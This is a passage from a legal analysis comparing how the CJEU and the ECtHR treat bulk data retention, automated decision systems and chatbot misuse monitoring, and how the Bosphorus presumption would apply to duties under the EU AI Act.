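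The CJEU used to cite the ECHR much more often. Between 1998 and 2005, according to an earlier study that de Búrca quotes, it cited the ECHR 7.5 times as often as all other human rights instruments combined. The later numbers suggest that it preferred to build on the EU's own catalogue of rights, but they don't show that it disagreed with the ECtHR, because the CJEU writes short judgments and may follow another court without saying so. De Búrca finds that defence unconvincing because outsiders can't tell which judgments draw on other courts' rulings.

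For *The CJEU's reliance on the case law of the ECtHR* (2017), Krommendijk searched CJEU judgments, orders and advocates general's opinions from December 2014 to June 2017 for the ECtHR's name and found it in 138 documents from 98 cases. Relations between the courts were tense at the time because the CJEU had just blocked the EU's accession to the ECHR. He found that the CJEU had become more reluctant to give ECtHR judgments formal legal weight but had not contradicted them. His earlier interviews with CJEU judges and staff suggested that they wanted to avoid open conflict.

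One of his own examples fits this finding badly, because it shows that a citation can hide a disagreement. In *Achbita* (2017), a company in Belgium had dismissed a receptionist who wanted to wear an Islamic headscarf at work. The CJEU cited an ECtHR judgment to support the company's wish to appear neutral to customers. It did not mention that the ECtHR, in the same paragraph, had criticised British courts for giving an employer's similar wish too much weight.

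In data protection cases, the CJEU came to cite the ECtHR less. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) drew on ECtHR judgments at several points, but *Schrems I* (2015) cited none. In *Tele2* (2016), the CJEU declined to consider whether the Charter protects personal data more strongly than the ECHR does, partly because Article 8 of the Charter has no ECHR counterpart. Krommendijk suggests that the CJEU may simply have stopped repeating sources that it had incorporated into earlier judgments. Psychogiopoulou's *Judicial Dialogue and Digitalization* (2022) examines CJEU cases on new technologies and finds that the court's use of ECtHR case law was "not cosmetic" and that this case law sometimes supplied part of the reasoning.

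The CJEU also has far more of its own case law to cite. Łazowski (2024), in *Ten Years On*, counted 2,441 documents from the EU courts that mentioned the Charter between December 2014 and July 2024, though he warns that repeated searches gave different totals.

Renberg and Tolley (2021) mapped citations among the ECtHR, the CJEU and high national courts, and found a structure closer to a network than a hierarchy. In a speech as president of the ECtHR, O'Leary (2023) rejected the view that the two courts' case law is "repeatedly and significantly divergent". Comparing how the courts decided similar cases is more informative, because citation counts reveal little about how cases were decided and a court president has good reason to stress harmony.

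### Bulk collection of communications data

Traffic and location data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep such data on practically everyone for six months to two years, in case the police needed it. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the CJEU declared the directive invalid. The directive covered people with no connection to serious crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the data.

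In *Tele2*, the CJEU applied the same reasoning to national laws. To fight serious crime, states could make companies keep data on a particular group or area, but not on the whole population. National courts and parliaments resisted these rulings, as Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025) note in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms*. Governments argued that the police cannot know in advance whose data they will need.

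In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU relaxed its position and held that a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, if a court or independent body can review the order. It also allowed states to make companies keep everyone's IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to fight serious crime. But in *Privacy International*, decided the same day, the CJEU held that the United Kingdom could not make companies hand over traffic data in bulk to its intelligence agencies, even to protect national security.

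The ECtHR was more permissive in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021. The case concerned the British intelligence agency GCHQ, which was intercepting communications on internet cables and searching them for items of interest. The ECtHR held that states may intercept communications in bulk, including their content, if they provide "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset. The agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards.

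The ECtHR found that the United Kingdom had violated the ECHR, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception. On the same day, in *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden*, it found that Sweden had also violated the ECHR, although a special court authorised interception there. Among other defects, Swedish law did not require the intercepting agency to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners.

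The CJEU banned compulsory bulk transfers of traffic data, while the ECtHR allowed agencies to collect even the content of messages if the safeguards were good enough. Jurisdiction partly explains the difference. EU law applies when a state imposes duties on companies, but not when an intelligence agency taps a cable itself, so the CJEU could not have decided *Big Brother Watch*. The difference is one of strictness, because a state that obeys the CJEU's ban does not breach the ECHR by doing so.

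The two courts' rulings have since become more similar. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), prosecutors had used phone records to help convict a judge of taking bribes. Slovenian law had required companies to keep everyone's phone data for 14 months. The ECtHR took account of the CJEU's judgments and held that this general retention violated the right to private life, because nothing in the law limited it to what was necessary. It found that the authorities' use of the records violated the same right for the same reason.

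Two days earlier, the ECtHR had decided *Podchasov v Russia*. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of messages for up to six months and to help the security services decrypt them. Telegram had refused to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects, saying it could do so only by weakening encryption for all users. The ECtHR found the decryption requirement disproportionate.

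In *Podchasov*, the ECtHR adopted a test from *Schrems I*, where the CJEU had held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. No public interest can justify such a measure under the Charter. The ECtHR added the words "without sufficient safeguards", which keeps the test compatible with *Big Brother Watch* but could lead the two courts to different results when safeguards are strong.

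The CJEU became more permissive in a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (C-470/21, 2024), which concerned a French authority that warns people who share pirated files. It allowed states to require companies to retain all users' IP addresses to fight any crime, provided that the companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can build a picture of a person's private life. The authority could usually identify the person behind an address without prior approval from a court or independent body, but needed it where linking the name to the files could reveal sensitive details about that person.

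EU law may now be less strict than the ECHR on whether bulk data collection needs independent approval in advance. In *Latombe* (2025), the General Court rejected a French politician's challenge to the latest arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States. It held that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority, as long as judicial review is possible afterwards, according to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights requires independent authorisation at the outset under *Big Brother Watch*. The comparison is imperfect, because the General Court was judging a foreign legal system rather than the conduct of a state bound by the ECHR. But if the same standard applied inside the EU, it would be hard to reconcile with Article 52(3) of the Charter. Latombe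 has appealed, so the Court of Justice can decide whether later review is enough.

Lynskey and colleagues cite the American critics Propp and Swire, who complained of a double standard after *Schrems II*, arguing that the CJEU had judged the United States by an idealised standard although the EU does not supervise its own members' national security practices. The ECtHR does supervise those practices, and in *Big Brother Watch* it accepted more surveillance than the CJEU's language about the United States might suggest.

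### The French response

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted the CJEU's rules but preserved most of the practice they were meant to restrict. After the first *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, the French government asked the Conseil d'État to disregard the ruling, arguing that the CJEU had exceeded its powers. In *French Data Network* (April 2021), the Conseil d'État refused to review whether the CJEU had done so, but said it would not apply EU law where doing so would deprive constitutional aims such as preventing terrorism of effective protection.

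The Conseil d'État then avoided having to choose. It found that France faced a serious threat to national security, so the exception in the CJEU's ruling allowed companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a year. The government had to reassess the threat regularly and repeal the rules that required general retention of such data to fight ordinary crime. But the court also held that investigators of serious crime could ask companies to preserve data they already held for national security, so the police lost little in practice. Belgium's Constitutional Court, applying the same CJEU ruling, annulled its country's general retention law the next day.

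The CJEU ruled this out a year later. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), which arose from an Irish murder conviction, it held that the police may not investigate serious crime using data that companies retain for national security. French governments have continued to order general retention through one-year decrees.

Someone convicted in France on the basis of retained data can now use *Škoberne* to argue at the ECtHR that an emergency measure renewed every year amounts to general retention without real limits. If the ECtHR agreed, it would reinforce the CJEU's case law against a national court that had worked around it. The ECtHR might instead accept the French system because the government has to reassess the threat, which would make it more lenient than the CJEU.

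### Rulings on automated systems

The CJEU has gone much further than the ECtHR in setting rules for automated decisions. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it considered an EU directive that makes airlines give passenger data to the authorities, who compare it with databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive requires these criteria to be "pre-determined". The CJEU held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

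The court also reasoned more broadly that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result effectively. Human checks mattered too, because at least five out of six people the automated search flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

The first reason depends on the directive's wording and covers only systems that change while in use. That leaves out most deployed models, because their developers fix the weights before release. The second reason could apply to any system whose results nobody can explain, but the CJEU has so far not derived a general ban on opaque AI from it.

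In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Together with the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, this decision gives people a fairly strong right against companies whose systems rate them.

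The ECtHR's main judgment on AI is *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified him from images online, apparently using facial recognition, and then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him in the metro. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The ECtHR found violations of his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It said live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that states need detailed rules and strong safeguards before using it.

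In *Glukhin*, the ECtHR did not say whether the police may use facial recognition to look for a murder suspect or a missing child, which the AI Act allows under strict conditions. The case was also easy, because the protest was peaceful and Russian law set hardly any limits on the technology. A dispute about a system that complies with the AI Act would test the ECtHR's approach much better.

The two courts seem close on police biometrics in general. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the ECtHR found that the police could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people without convictions. The CJEU held in *JH* (2025) that national law need not set a maximum storage period for suspects' biometric and genetic data, provided the police regularly review whether keeping the data is strictly necessary. In *Comdribus* (March 2026), it held that the police may not routinely collect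 biometric data from all suspects and must give specific reasons in each case. EMR's selection of rulings up to April 2026 contains no ECtHR judgment on an AI system.

The ECtHR's Registry surveyed the existing case law in *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), a background paper for a 2025 judicial seminar. The paper covers freedom of expression, fair trials and discrimination, and states that it does not prejudge how the court will decide future AI cases. It opens with the principle from *Marper* that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The ECtHR could use that principle to be stricter with governments that adopt AI early. But on most questions about automated systems, the court has not yet said anything that could conflict with the CJEU's detailed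 rules.

### Monitoring chatbot users for misuse

Suppose a developer runs a classifier over every conversation with its chatbot to find users who want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Employees read the flagged conversations. The developer suspends some accounts and reports the worst cases to the police. It stores all conversations for 30 days and flagged ones for two years. The AI Act does not expressly require such monitoring, but the code of practice gives monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure.

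Most conversations that a classifier flagged as dangerous would probably be harmless. If 100 out of 100 million daily conversations are dangerous, a classifier might catch 95 of them and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 10,000. That would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The human check that the CJEU required for flagged airline passengers would be at least as important here.

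The two courts appear to differ on whether automated scanning is a serious interference in itself. In *Big Brother Watch*, the ECtHR said that interference becomes more serious as an operation moves from machine filtering to analysts examining a person's messages. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU treated automated analysis of all users' traffic data as a particularly serious interference even if nobody looked at the results. Under the ECtHR's approach, the developer could do a lot to justify its system by limiting what employees read and keep. Under the CJEU's approach, it would also have to justify scanning millions of people who had done nothing suspicious.

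Both cases concerned surveillance for the state, and judges may be more lenient with a company that checks its own product. The CJEU would settle the matter for EU law if a national court asked it, through a preliminary reference, whether the GDPR allows a chatbot provider to scan every conversation. The ECtHR would need a complaint against a state that had permitted or required the scanning before it could rule.

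EU law is stricter about the reason a developer needs for processing personal data. The GDPR requires a specific legal ground, and a developer would probably rely on its legitimate interest in keeping its service safe. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), however, the CJEU held that a company like Meta cannot in principle justify collecting data by an interest in helping the police, because this is unrelated to its business, though it may collect data for that purpose if the law requires it. The developer could therefore scan conversations to stop its model from being misused, but would find it harder to justify storing them mainly as evidence for the authorities.

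The ECtHR would ask whether the state's laws and courts adequately protected users. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages to his fiancée and brother. The ECtHR found a violation because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he had been warned, how far the monitoring went or whether a less intrusive method was available. A developer that tells users about the scanning, limits it and has a sound legal ground under the GDPR would probably satisfy both courts. A CJEU ruling on whether misuse detection counts as a legitimate interest would remove most of the doubt.

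The two courts also differ on whether a developer must explain a suspension. If the classifier suspends accounts by itself, and losing access significantly affects a user, the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests that the developer must explain the result. That explanation could teach dangerous users how to avoid detection. The CJEU could resolve this problem by deciding whether security, like trade secrets, can justify giving the explanation only to an authority or court. The ECtHR has not recognised a similar right against private companies, but it expects safeguards when the state uses secretly collected evidence. In *Yakymchuk v Ukraine* (2025), it found violations after security officers covertly filmed a former judge in her office and the Ukrainian courts denied her access to the decisions authorising the surveillance. If the police prosecute a user after a developer reports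 her, she might rely on that judgment to obtain more of the evidence against her.

After an attack, a government might order AI companies to keep all conversations for a year to help the police. The CJEU's ban on general data retention for fighting crime would probably apply, because *La Quadrature du Net* extended it beyond telecoms companies to hosting services and because conversations reveal much more than traffic data. The ECtHR would probably also find a violation, based on *Škoberne* and *Podchasov*.

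The duties would become incompatible if the ECtHR required general data retention. It came closest to this in *K.U. v Finland* (2008). Somebody had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not allow the police to make the internet provider reveal who had done it. The ECtHR found that Finland had failed to protect the boy. It required a way to identify the offender, but did not require Finland to keep data on everyone. The CJEU has accepted that states have such duties to protect people, and it allows general retention of IP addresses to help states meet them.

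A targeted order to preserve flagged conversations would therefore have a good chance of satisfying both courts. They would conflict directly only if the ECtHR required states to keep unflagged conversations too, which *Škoberne* makes unlikely. A preliminary reference about a national law limited to flagged conversations would show how much discretion states have.

In *Russmedia* (2025), the CJEU came close to holding that the duty to protect one person can require scanning what others submit. Someone had placed an offensive advertisement about a woman, with her photographs, on a Romanian online marketplace. The CJEU held that the marketplace's operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person the data concerns. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless that person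 has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The operator can only do this by examining all the advertisements it receives.

A private conversation with a chatbot differs from *Russmedia* because the developer does not publish it. A chatbot that can post messages or create public web pages for its users would be closer to that case. If the CJEU extended the *Russmedia* duty to such services, a user could complain to the ECtHR that her state had required too much monitoring. The CJEU could then be stricter than the ECtHR in protecting the victim's rights, but less strict in protecting the user's.

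A developer could encrypt conversations so that even its own employees can't read them. Regulators might object that the developer could then no longer detect misuse. If the CJEU interpreted Article 55 as requiring developers to be able to read every conversation, a state that enforced this interpretation could violate the ECHR under *Podchasov*, although states do not currently enforce Article 55. The CJEU could avoid the conflict by holding that developers may reduce the risk in other ways, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, if these work well enough without access to users' conversations.

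## Whether the European Court of Human Rights can review duties that come from EU law

The ECtHR hears complaints only against states, so it can consider a duty in the AI Act only by reviewing the conduct of a state body, such as a court that applies the Act or a police force that uses a system the Act permits. How closely it reviews that conduct depends on the presumption of equivalent protection, which it developed in cases unrelated to AI, mostly about sanctions, asylum and arrest warrants.

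### From a competition fine to a seized aircraft

*M. & Co. v Germany* (1990) concerned a fine that the European Commission had imposed on a German company for breaking competition rules. The CJEU reduced the fine, and the German justice minister then authorised its collection. The company complained that Germany should first have checked whether the EU's procedure had been fair. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints for the ECtHR until 1998, declared the complaint inadmissible. It held that states could transfer powers to an international organisation if the organisation gave fundamental rights equivalent protection, and that the European Communities did so.

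*Matthews v United Kingdom* (1999) showed that states could still be responsible for what they had agreed with each other. Denise Matthews lived in Gibraltar and could not vote in the 1994 European Parliament election, because the member states had agreed that the UK would hold it only within the UK. The ECtHR found a violation of her right to free elections. It held the UK responsible for the consequences of the Maastricht Treaty, together with the other parties, because the UK had freely entered into the treaty, which extended the Parliament's powers. The CJEU could not have helped Matthews, because it cannot review the validity of the EU's treaties. It can annul the AI Act, which is ordinary legislation, so *Matthews* is a weak precedent for complaints about the Act.

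The leading case began in Dublin in 1993, when the Irish transport minister impounded an aircraft under an EU regulation that carried out United Nations sanctions against Yugoslavia. The Turkish charter company Bosphorus had leased the aircraft from Yugoslav Airlines and sent it to Ireland for maintenance. The Irish High Court ruled for the company, but the Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the regulation covered the aircraft, and the CJEU held in 1996 that it did. The company lost about three years of a four-year lease and received no compensation.

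In *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights had to reconcile two principles. States may transfer powers to an organisation that is not a party to the ECHR, but they remain responsible for everything their own authorities do, even to meet an international obligation. Otherwise, they could limit the ECHR at will by transferring powers. The court treated a state's action as justified if the state did no more than carry out its obligations to an organisation that gave rights at least equivalent protection. By "equivalent" it meant "comparable", because requiring identical protection could harm international cooperation.

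The ECtHR then found that the EU's protection of fundamental rights was equivalent in both substance and enforcement. On substance, the CJEU treated respect for those rights as a condition for the legality of EU acts and referred extensively to the ECHR and the ECtHR's judgments. Enforcement was harder to establish because individuals could rarely bring cases to the CJEU themselves. The ECtHR relied partly on the national courts, which apply EU law and can refer questions to the CJEU. It also relied on cases brought by EU institutions and member states, which protect individuals indirectly. The judges unanimously found no violation.

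The finding of equivalence is not permanent. *European Union law in the Court's case-law* (2025), a guide by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), notes that the court now also considers whether the EU complies with Article 52(3) of the EU Charter, which ties many Charter rights to the ECHR. If the CJEU regularly gave those rights a narrower meaning than the ECHR does, the ECtHR could withdraw the presumption.

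The presumption does not in principle cover the law of the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's internal market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If the AI Act applied there, the ECtHR could fully review a Norwegian authority's decision even though the presumption would cover the same decision in Sweden.

### The test in four steps

The ECtHR has refined the *Bosphorus* test in later cases. It now involves four questions:

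1. Did a state act, or fail to act when it should have? If only an EU institution was involved, the complaint is inadmissible.
2. Did EU law leave the state any discretion? If it did, the ECtHR reviews the state's conduct fully.
3. Did the EU's machinery for supervising fundamental rights operate to its full potential? If it did not, the court again carries out a full review.
4. Was the protection of the applicant's rights manifestly deficient? If not, the state wins without further examination.

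A regulation normally leaves states less discretion than a directive, which sets a result and lets them choose the means. But the type of legislation does not by itself determine how much discretion a state has. In *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development v Ireland* (2018), Ireland had temporarily banned fishing for mussel seed after losing a case at the CJEU. The ECtHR held that the presumption did not apply, because the CJEU's judgment required a particular result but apparently did not prescribe the means, and Ireland had some room to negotiate the steps with the European Commission.

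The requirement to use the EU's supervisory machinery usually concerns preliminary references. In *Michaud v France* (2012), a lawyer challenged French rules that implemented EU directives by requiring lawyers to report clients they suspected of money laundering. France's highest administrative court refused to ask the CJEU about them, although the CJEU had never examined the right at stake. The ECtHR therefore reviewed the rules itself.

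The ECtHR was less demanding in *Avotiņš v Latvia* (2016). A Cypriot court had ordered a Latvian man to repay a debt, and he argued that it had never properly summoned him. The Latvian Supreme Court enforced the judgment without consulting the CJEU. The ECtHR still applied the presumption, because the man had neither requested a reference nor made a specific argument about the EU regulation's compatibility with fundamental rights. A company that wants a full review later should therefore ask the national court for a reference and explain exactly why the EU rule threatens its rights.

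National courts can refuse such requests, but the highest courts must give reasons. In *Sanofi Pasteur v France* (2020), the ECtHR found a violation of the right to a fair hearing because the French court had not properly explained its refusal. The ECtHR's online case list, *ECHR / EU*, includes a similar dispute about Germany's Federal Court of Justice, *Gondert v Germany* (December 2025). This duty to give reasons is separate from the presumption, so an applicant can complain about an unexplained refusal even if the EU rule would survive review.

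"Manifestly deficient" is the vaguest part of the test. In *Bosphorus*, the Strasbourg court dealt with it in a few sentences, referring to the nature of the interference, the aims of the sanctions and the CJEU's ruling. In *Avotiņš*, it looked more closely and found a defect in the Latvian court's review, which had not checked whether the man could have appealed in Cyprus. But Cypriot law gave him a realistic opportunity to appeal, which he had not used, so the Strasbourg court called the defect regrettable but not manifest.

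The applicant can still lose if the presumption fails. The ECtHR treats compliance with EU law as a legitimate interest of considerable weight, and it found no violation in *Michaud* or the mussel case after full review.

### Asylum transfers

The test has been hardest to apply to the EU principle of mutual trust, which requires each member state to presume, except in exceptional circumstances, that the others respect fundamental rights. A court in one member state can therefore enforce a judgment from another without examining the whole case again. But the ECHR requires a state to examine a serious claim that sending someone abroad would expose them to inhuman treatment.

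The EU's Dublin rules decide which country must examine an asylum claim. In *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium had sent an Afghan man back to Greece, where he had entered the EU. Asylum seekers there faced degrading conditions and had little chance of a proper hearing. Belgium said it was applying the Dublin regulation, but the regulation also allowed it to examine the claim itself. The ECtHR held that Belgium therefore had discretion, so the presumption did not apply, and found that both countries had violated the Convention.

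The CJEU responded eleven months later in *N.S.* (2011), a case about another Afghan asylum seeker, whom the United Kingdom wanted to return to Greece. The court drew on *M.S.S.* and held that a state must not transfer an asylum seeker if it cannot be unaware that systemic deficiencies in the receiving country create a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. This largely removed the conflict over Greece but left open what should happen if the asylum system worked reasonably well and only a particular person was in danger.

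*Tarakhel v Switzerland* (2014) concerned Switzerland's plan to send an Afghan couple and their six children to Italy under the Dublin rules, which Switzerland applies by agreement with the EU. Although the ECtHR did not find that Italy's whole system had failed, it held that Switzerland would violate the ECHR unless Italy first guaranteed that it would keep the family together in accommodation suitable for the children.

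The CJEU moved closer to this position in *C.K.* (2017). A Syrian woman in Slovenia had serious psychiatric problems after giving birth, and Croatia was responsible for her asylum claim. The CJEU held that a transfer could itself amount to inhuman treatment if it risked significantly and permanently worsening her health, even if Croatia's asylum system had no systemic flaws. In these asylum cases, the CJEU adjusted its reading of EU law after the ECtHR had insisted on its own standard. But national courts had to reconcile the two standards themselves during the more than two years between *Tarakhel* and *C.K.*

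### Arrest warrants and the first rebuttal

A European arrest warrant requires one member state to surrender a suspect or convicted person to another. In *Aranyosi and Căldăraru* (2016), a German court asked the CJEU whether it had to surrender two men to Hungary and Romania, where prisons were badly overcrowded. The CJEU set out a two-stage test. The court deciding on surrender must first look for systemic or general deficiencies in the other state's prisons. If it finds them, it must ask that state for information and assess whether this particular person would face a real risk of inhuman treatment. If it cannot rule out the risk, it must postpone the surrender.

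The ECtHR applied the presumption to this system in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v France* (2021). France had agreed to surrender both men to Romania to serve prison sentences. In Moldovan's case, the ECtHR held that French judges had no independent discretion, because the CJEU had strictly defined how they must assess the risk of inhuman treatment, and that there was no serious unanswered question for the CJEU. But it found that the judges had enough evidence, including earlier ECtHR judgments on Romanian prisons, to recognise that Moldovan faced a real risk. It concluded that protection had been manifestly deficient and that France had violated the ban on inhuman treatment. Moldovan was the first applicant in nearly 16 years to rebut the presumption.

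Sweden had recognised Bivolaru as a refugee from Romania, and the CJEU had never decided how refugee status affects a warrant. The French court had refused to refer that question to the CJEU, so the presumption did not apply to his complaint. He still lost, because he had not shown a real risk. Moldovan won despite the presumption, mainly because he had much better evidence than Bivolaru.

Imamović (2024), in *Post-EU Accession to the ECHR*, reviews the main cases from 2005 to 2021 and criticises the court's approach as inconsistent. She doubts that French judges had no discretion, because they had to find and weigh evidence about prison conditions. National courts also differ in how readily they refuse warrants from the same country. Her criticism is persuasive as far as it concerns the evidence, because French judges had to answer the questions the CJEU prescribed for themselves.

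A state can also violate the ECHR by refusing to surrender someone. In *Romeo Castaño v Belgium* (2019), Belgian courts had refused to send a murder suspect to Spain because of the risk of inhuman detention conditions. The victim's children complained that this prevented a trial. The ECtHR accepted that such a risk could justify a refusal. But it found a violation because the Belgian courts had not examined current conditions there in enough detail, and this result supported the EU's system of cooperation.

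Mutual trust and the presumption can also combine to leave a violation unexamined. A national court may decline to check what happened in another EU country because it has to trust that country, and the ECtHR may then limit its own review because of the presumption. The ECtHR acknowledged this problem in *Avotiņš* and held that national courts must examine a serious and substantiated complaint that the protection of a Convention right was manifestly deficient if EU law offers no remedy.

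Pergantis (2024), in *Recalibrating the 'Strict Obligations' Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection*, calls the result a "double hurdle" for applicants. He thinks the court recognised the injustice and, from *Avotiņš* onwards, stretched the idea of a strict obligation so that it could examine cases more closely. In his view, this made the doctrine fairer but less coherent.

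### Fingerprints and later cases

The first application after *Bivolaru* that matters for AI came from Wilhelmus Willems, who refused to give biometric data, his fingerprints, for a Dutch passport. An EU regulation required states to store fingerprints on a chip in the passport, and Dutch law at the time also provided for a database. A Dutch court asked the CJEU whether the regulation was valid, but withdrew the question after the CJEU upheld the regulation in a German case, *Schwarz* (2013).

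In *Willems v. the Netherlands* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected Willems's complaint about the passport chip. EU law required the chip and allowed no exception for conscientious objectors. The CJEU had already examined the essential issue, although in response to another man's arguments, and the Dutch court had dealt with Willems's remaining arguments in detail. The European Court of Human Rights therefore found that protection was not manifestly deficient. The same passport application also involved a national choice, because EU law did not require the fingerprint database. The Dutch court had itself found that demanding fingerprints for the database violated the ECHR, since the authorities could not guarantee secure storage.

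The Registry's guide gives no example of the court applying the presumption after 2021, and its only example of a rebuttal is Moldovan's case. Later cases have mostly concerned choices that EU law left to the state or arrangements that states made themselves. Another Registry document, *ECHR Leading judgments on EU Law* (2025), includes *H.T. v Germany and Greece* (2024), in which Germany had returned an asylum seeker to Greece under an administrative arrangement. The court found that Germany had violated the ECHR because nothing guaranteed him access to an effective asylum procedure in Greece.

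*M.B. v Netherlands* (2024) shows why states' discretion under EU law matters to the relationship between the two courts. An EU directive allows states to detain asylum seekers to protect national security or public order. The CJEU upheld that provision in *J.N.* (2016), finding it consistent with the ECtHR's case law. In *M.B.*, the ECtHR held that the ECHR permits immigration detention only to prevent unauthorised entry or to carry out a deportation, so the Netherlands had violated a man's right to liberty by detaining him on public-order grounds while assessing his asylum claim.

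The two rulings do not flatly contradict each other, because J.N. was already under an order to leave the country. But a state that relied only on the directive would now risk violating the ECHR. It can avoid that risk by not using such detention, which the directive permits but does not require. The AI Act contains similar permissions, including in its rules on live facial recognition.

### When an EU institution acts alone

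None of these cases helps an applicant whose complaint concerns only an EU institution. The European Commission dismissed Bernard Connolly, a British economist on its staff, after he published a book that strongly criticised European monetary policy. The EU courts upheld the dismissal, and he then complained to the ECtHR against the 15 states that were EU members at the time. The European Court of Human Rights (2008) declared the complaint inadmissible. Only EU bodies had dealt with his dismissal, and no state had intervened directly or indirectly, so the states could not be held responsible and the court did not reach the presumption.

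In *Kokkelvisserij v Netherlands* (2009), an association of Dutch cockle fishers complained that the CJEU had not let it respond to the advocate general's opinion. Connolly had made a similar complaint about his own case at the CJEU. The ECtHR considered the fishers' complaint because a Dutch court had asked the CJEU for the ruling, which connected the complaint to a state. It then applied the presumption and found no manifest deficiency. The ECtHR can therefore review the CJEU's procedure after a preliminary reference but not after a direct challenge to an EU institution.

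The ECtHR could have decided in *Senator Lines* (2004) whether this also applies to fines by the European Commission. Senator Lines, a shipping company, faced a fine of €13.75 million for its part in a cartel and said that it would go bankrupt if it had to pay or provide a bank guarantee before the EU courts ruled. It complained against all 15 member states. But the General Court annulled the fine before the ECtHR could hold a hearing, and the ECtHR found that the company was not a victim because it had never had to pay. The ECtHR left open whether the states could have been responsible, but *Connolly* makes that unlikely.

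### Three cases under the AI Act

The European Court of Human Rights may review the same duty fully, lightly or not at all, depending on who applies it. The table shows the likely result in three situations.

| Question | A benefits office scores claimants | A court follows a CJEU ruling | The Commission fines a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a state act? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did EU law leave discretion? | Yes | Not if the ruling decides the case | Not relevant |
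| Did EU supervision operate fully? | Not relevant | Yes | Not relevant |
| What can the ECtHR do? | Review fully | Look for a manifest deficiency | Declare the complaint inadmissible |

Suppose a city's benefits office uses AI to estimate which claimants are likely to commit fraud, and suspends payments to those with the highest scores. The AI Act lists systems that decide whether people can receive or keep essential public benefits as high-risk, but it does not require anyone to use one. The city therefore could not argue that EU law had forced it to use the system, so a woman who lost her income for four months because of a mistaken score could obtain a full review by the ECtHR once she had used the national remedies. The city could still cite its compliance with the Act as evidence of good safeguards.

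A regulator may have less freedom than the benefits office. If a national authority orders a high-risk system off the market and another state objects, the European Commission decides whether the order was justified. If it was, the other member states must also take appropriate measures against the system. The provider could argue that the first state made its own choice and should face a full review. The other states would say that they were only carrying out the Commission's decision, and their case would be stronger if the decision specified which measure to take.

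The presumption matters most when a national court follows a CJEU ruling. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant based on a score from a high-risk recruitment tool, and she sues for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The national court asks the CJEU how detailed the explanation must be, and the CJEU answers that a list of the main factors is enough. The national court then dismisses her claim, and she complains to the ECtHR that she could not challenge her rejection effectively.

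This case closely resembles *Bosphorus*. The national judgment is an act of the state, the CJEU's ruling determined its outcome, and the preliminary reference shows that the EU's own review procedure was used. The applicant would have to show that the protection of her rights was manifestly deficient, which would be difficult if she had received some meaningful information. So the CJEU's reading could stand even if the ECtHR would have required a slightly fuller explanation in a case from outside the EU. The *Bosphorus* presumption allows the two courts to differ slightly in strictness without giving the state incompatible duties.

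The result could change if the CJEU left part of the decision to the national judge, as it did with trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An applicant who lost at that stage could argue that the judge used discretion, and the ECtHR could then review how the judge weighed the competing interests.

The frontier duties could reach the ECtHR in the same way. A victim of a cyberattack might sue a developer for damages, and the national court might ask the CJEU whether following the code of practice satisfies Article 55. If the CJEU said yes and the victim lost for that reason, she could complain that the state had not protected her. The ECtHR would probably apply the presumption to the part of the judgment that depended on Article 55.

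The European Court of Human Rights would find it much harder to review a fine that the European Commission imposes directly. Suppose the Commission fines a developer €300 million for inadequate testing and the EU courts uphold the fine. National authorities have made no decision, so the developer's complaint would fail at the first step, as Connolly's did. It would fail even if the Commission's reading of Article 55 were plainly incompatible with the ECHR, because the Court considers manifest deficiency only after the applicant has found a state to hold responsible.

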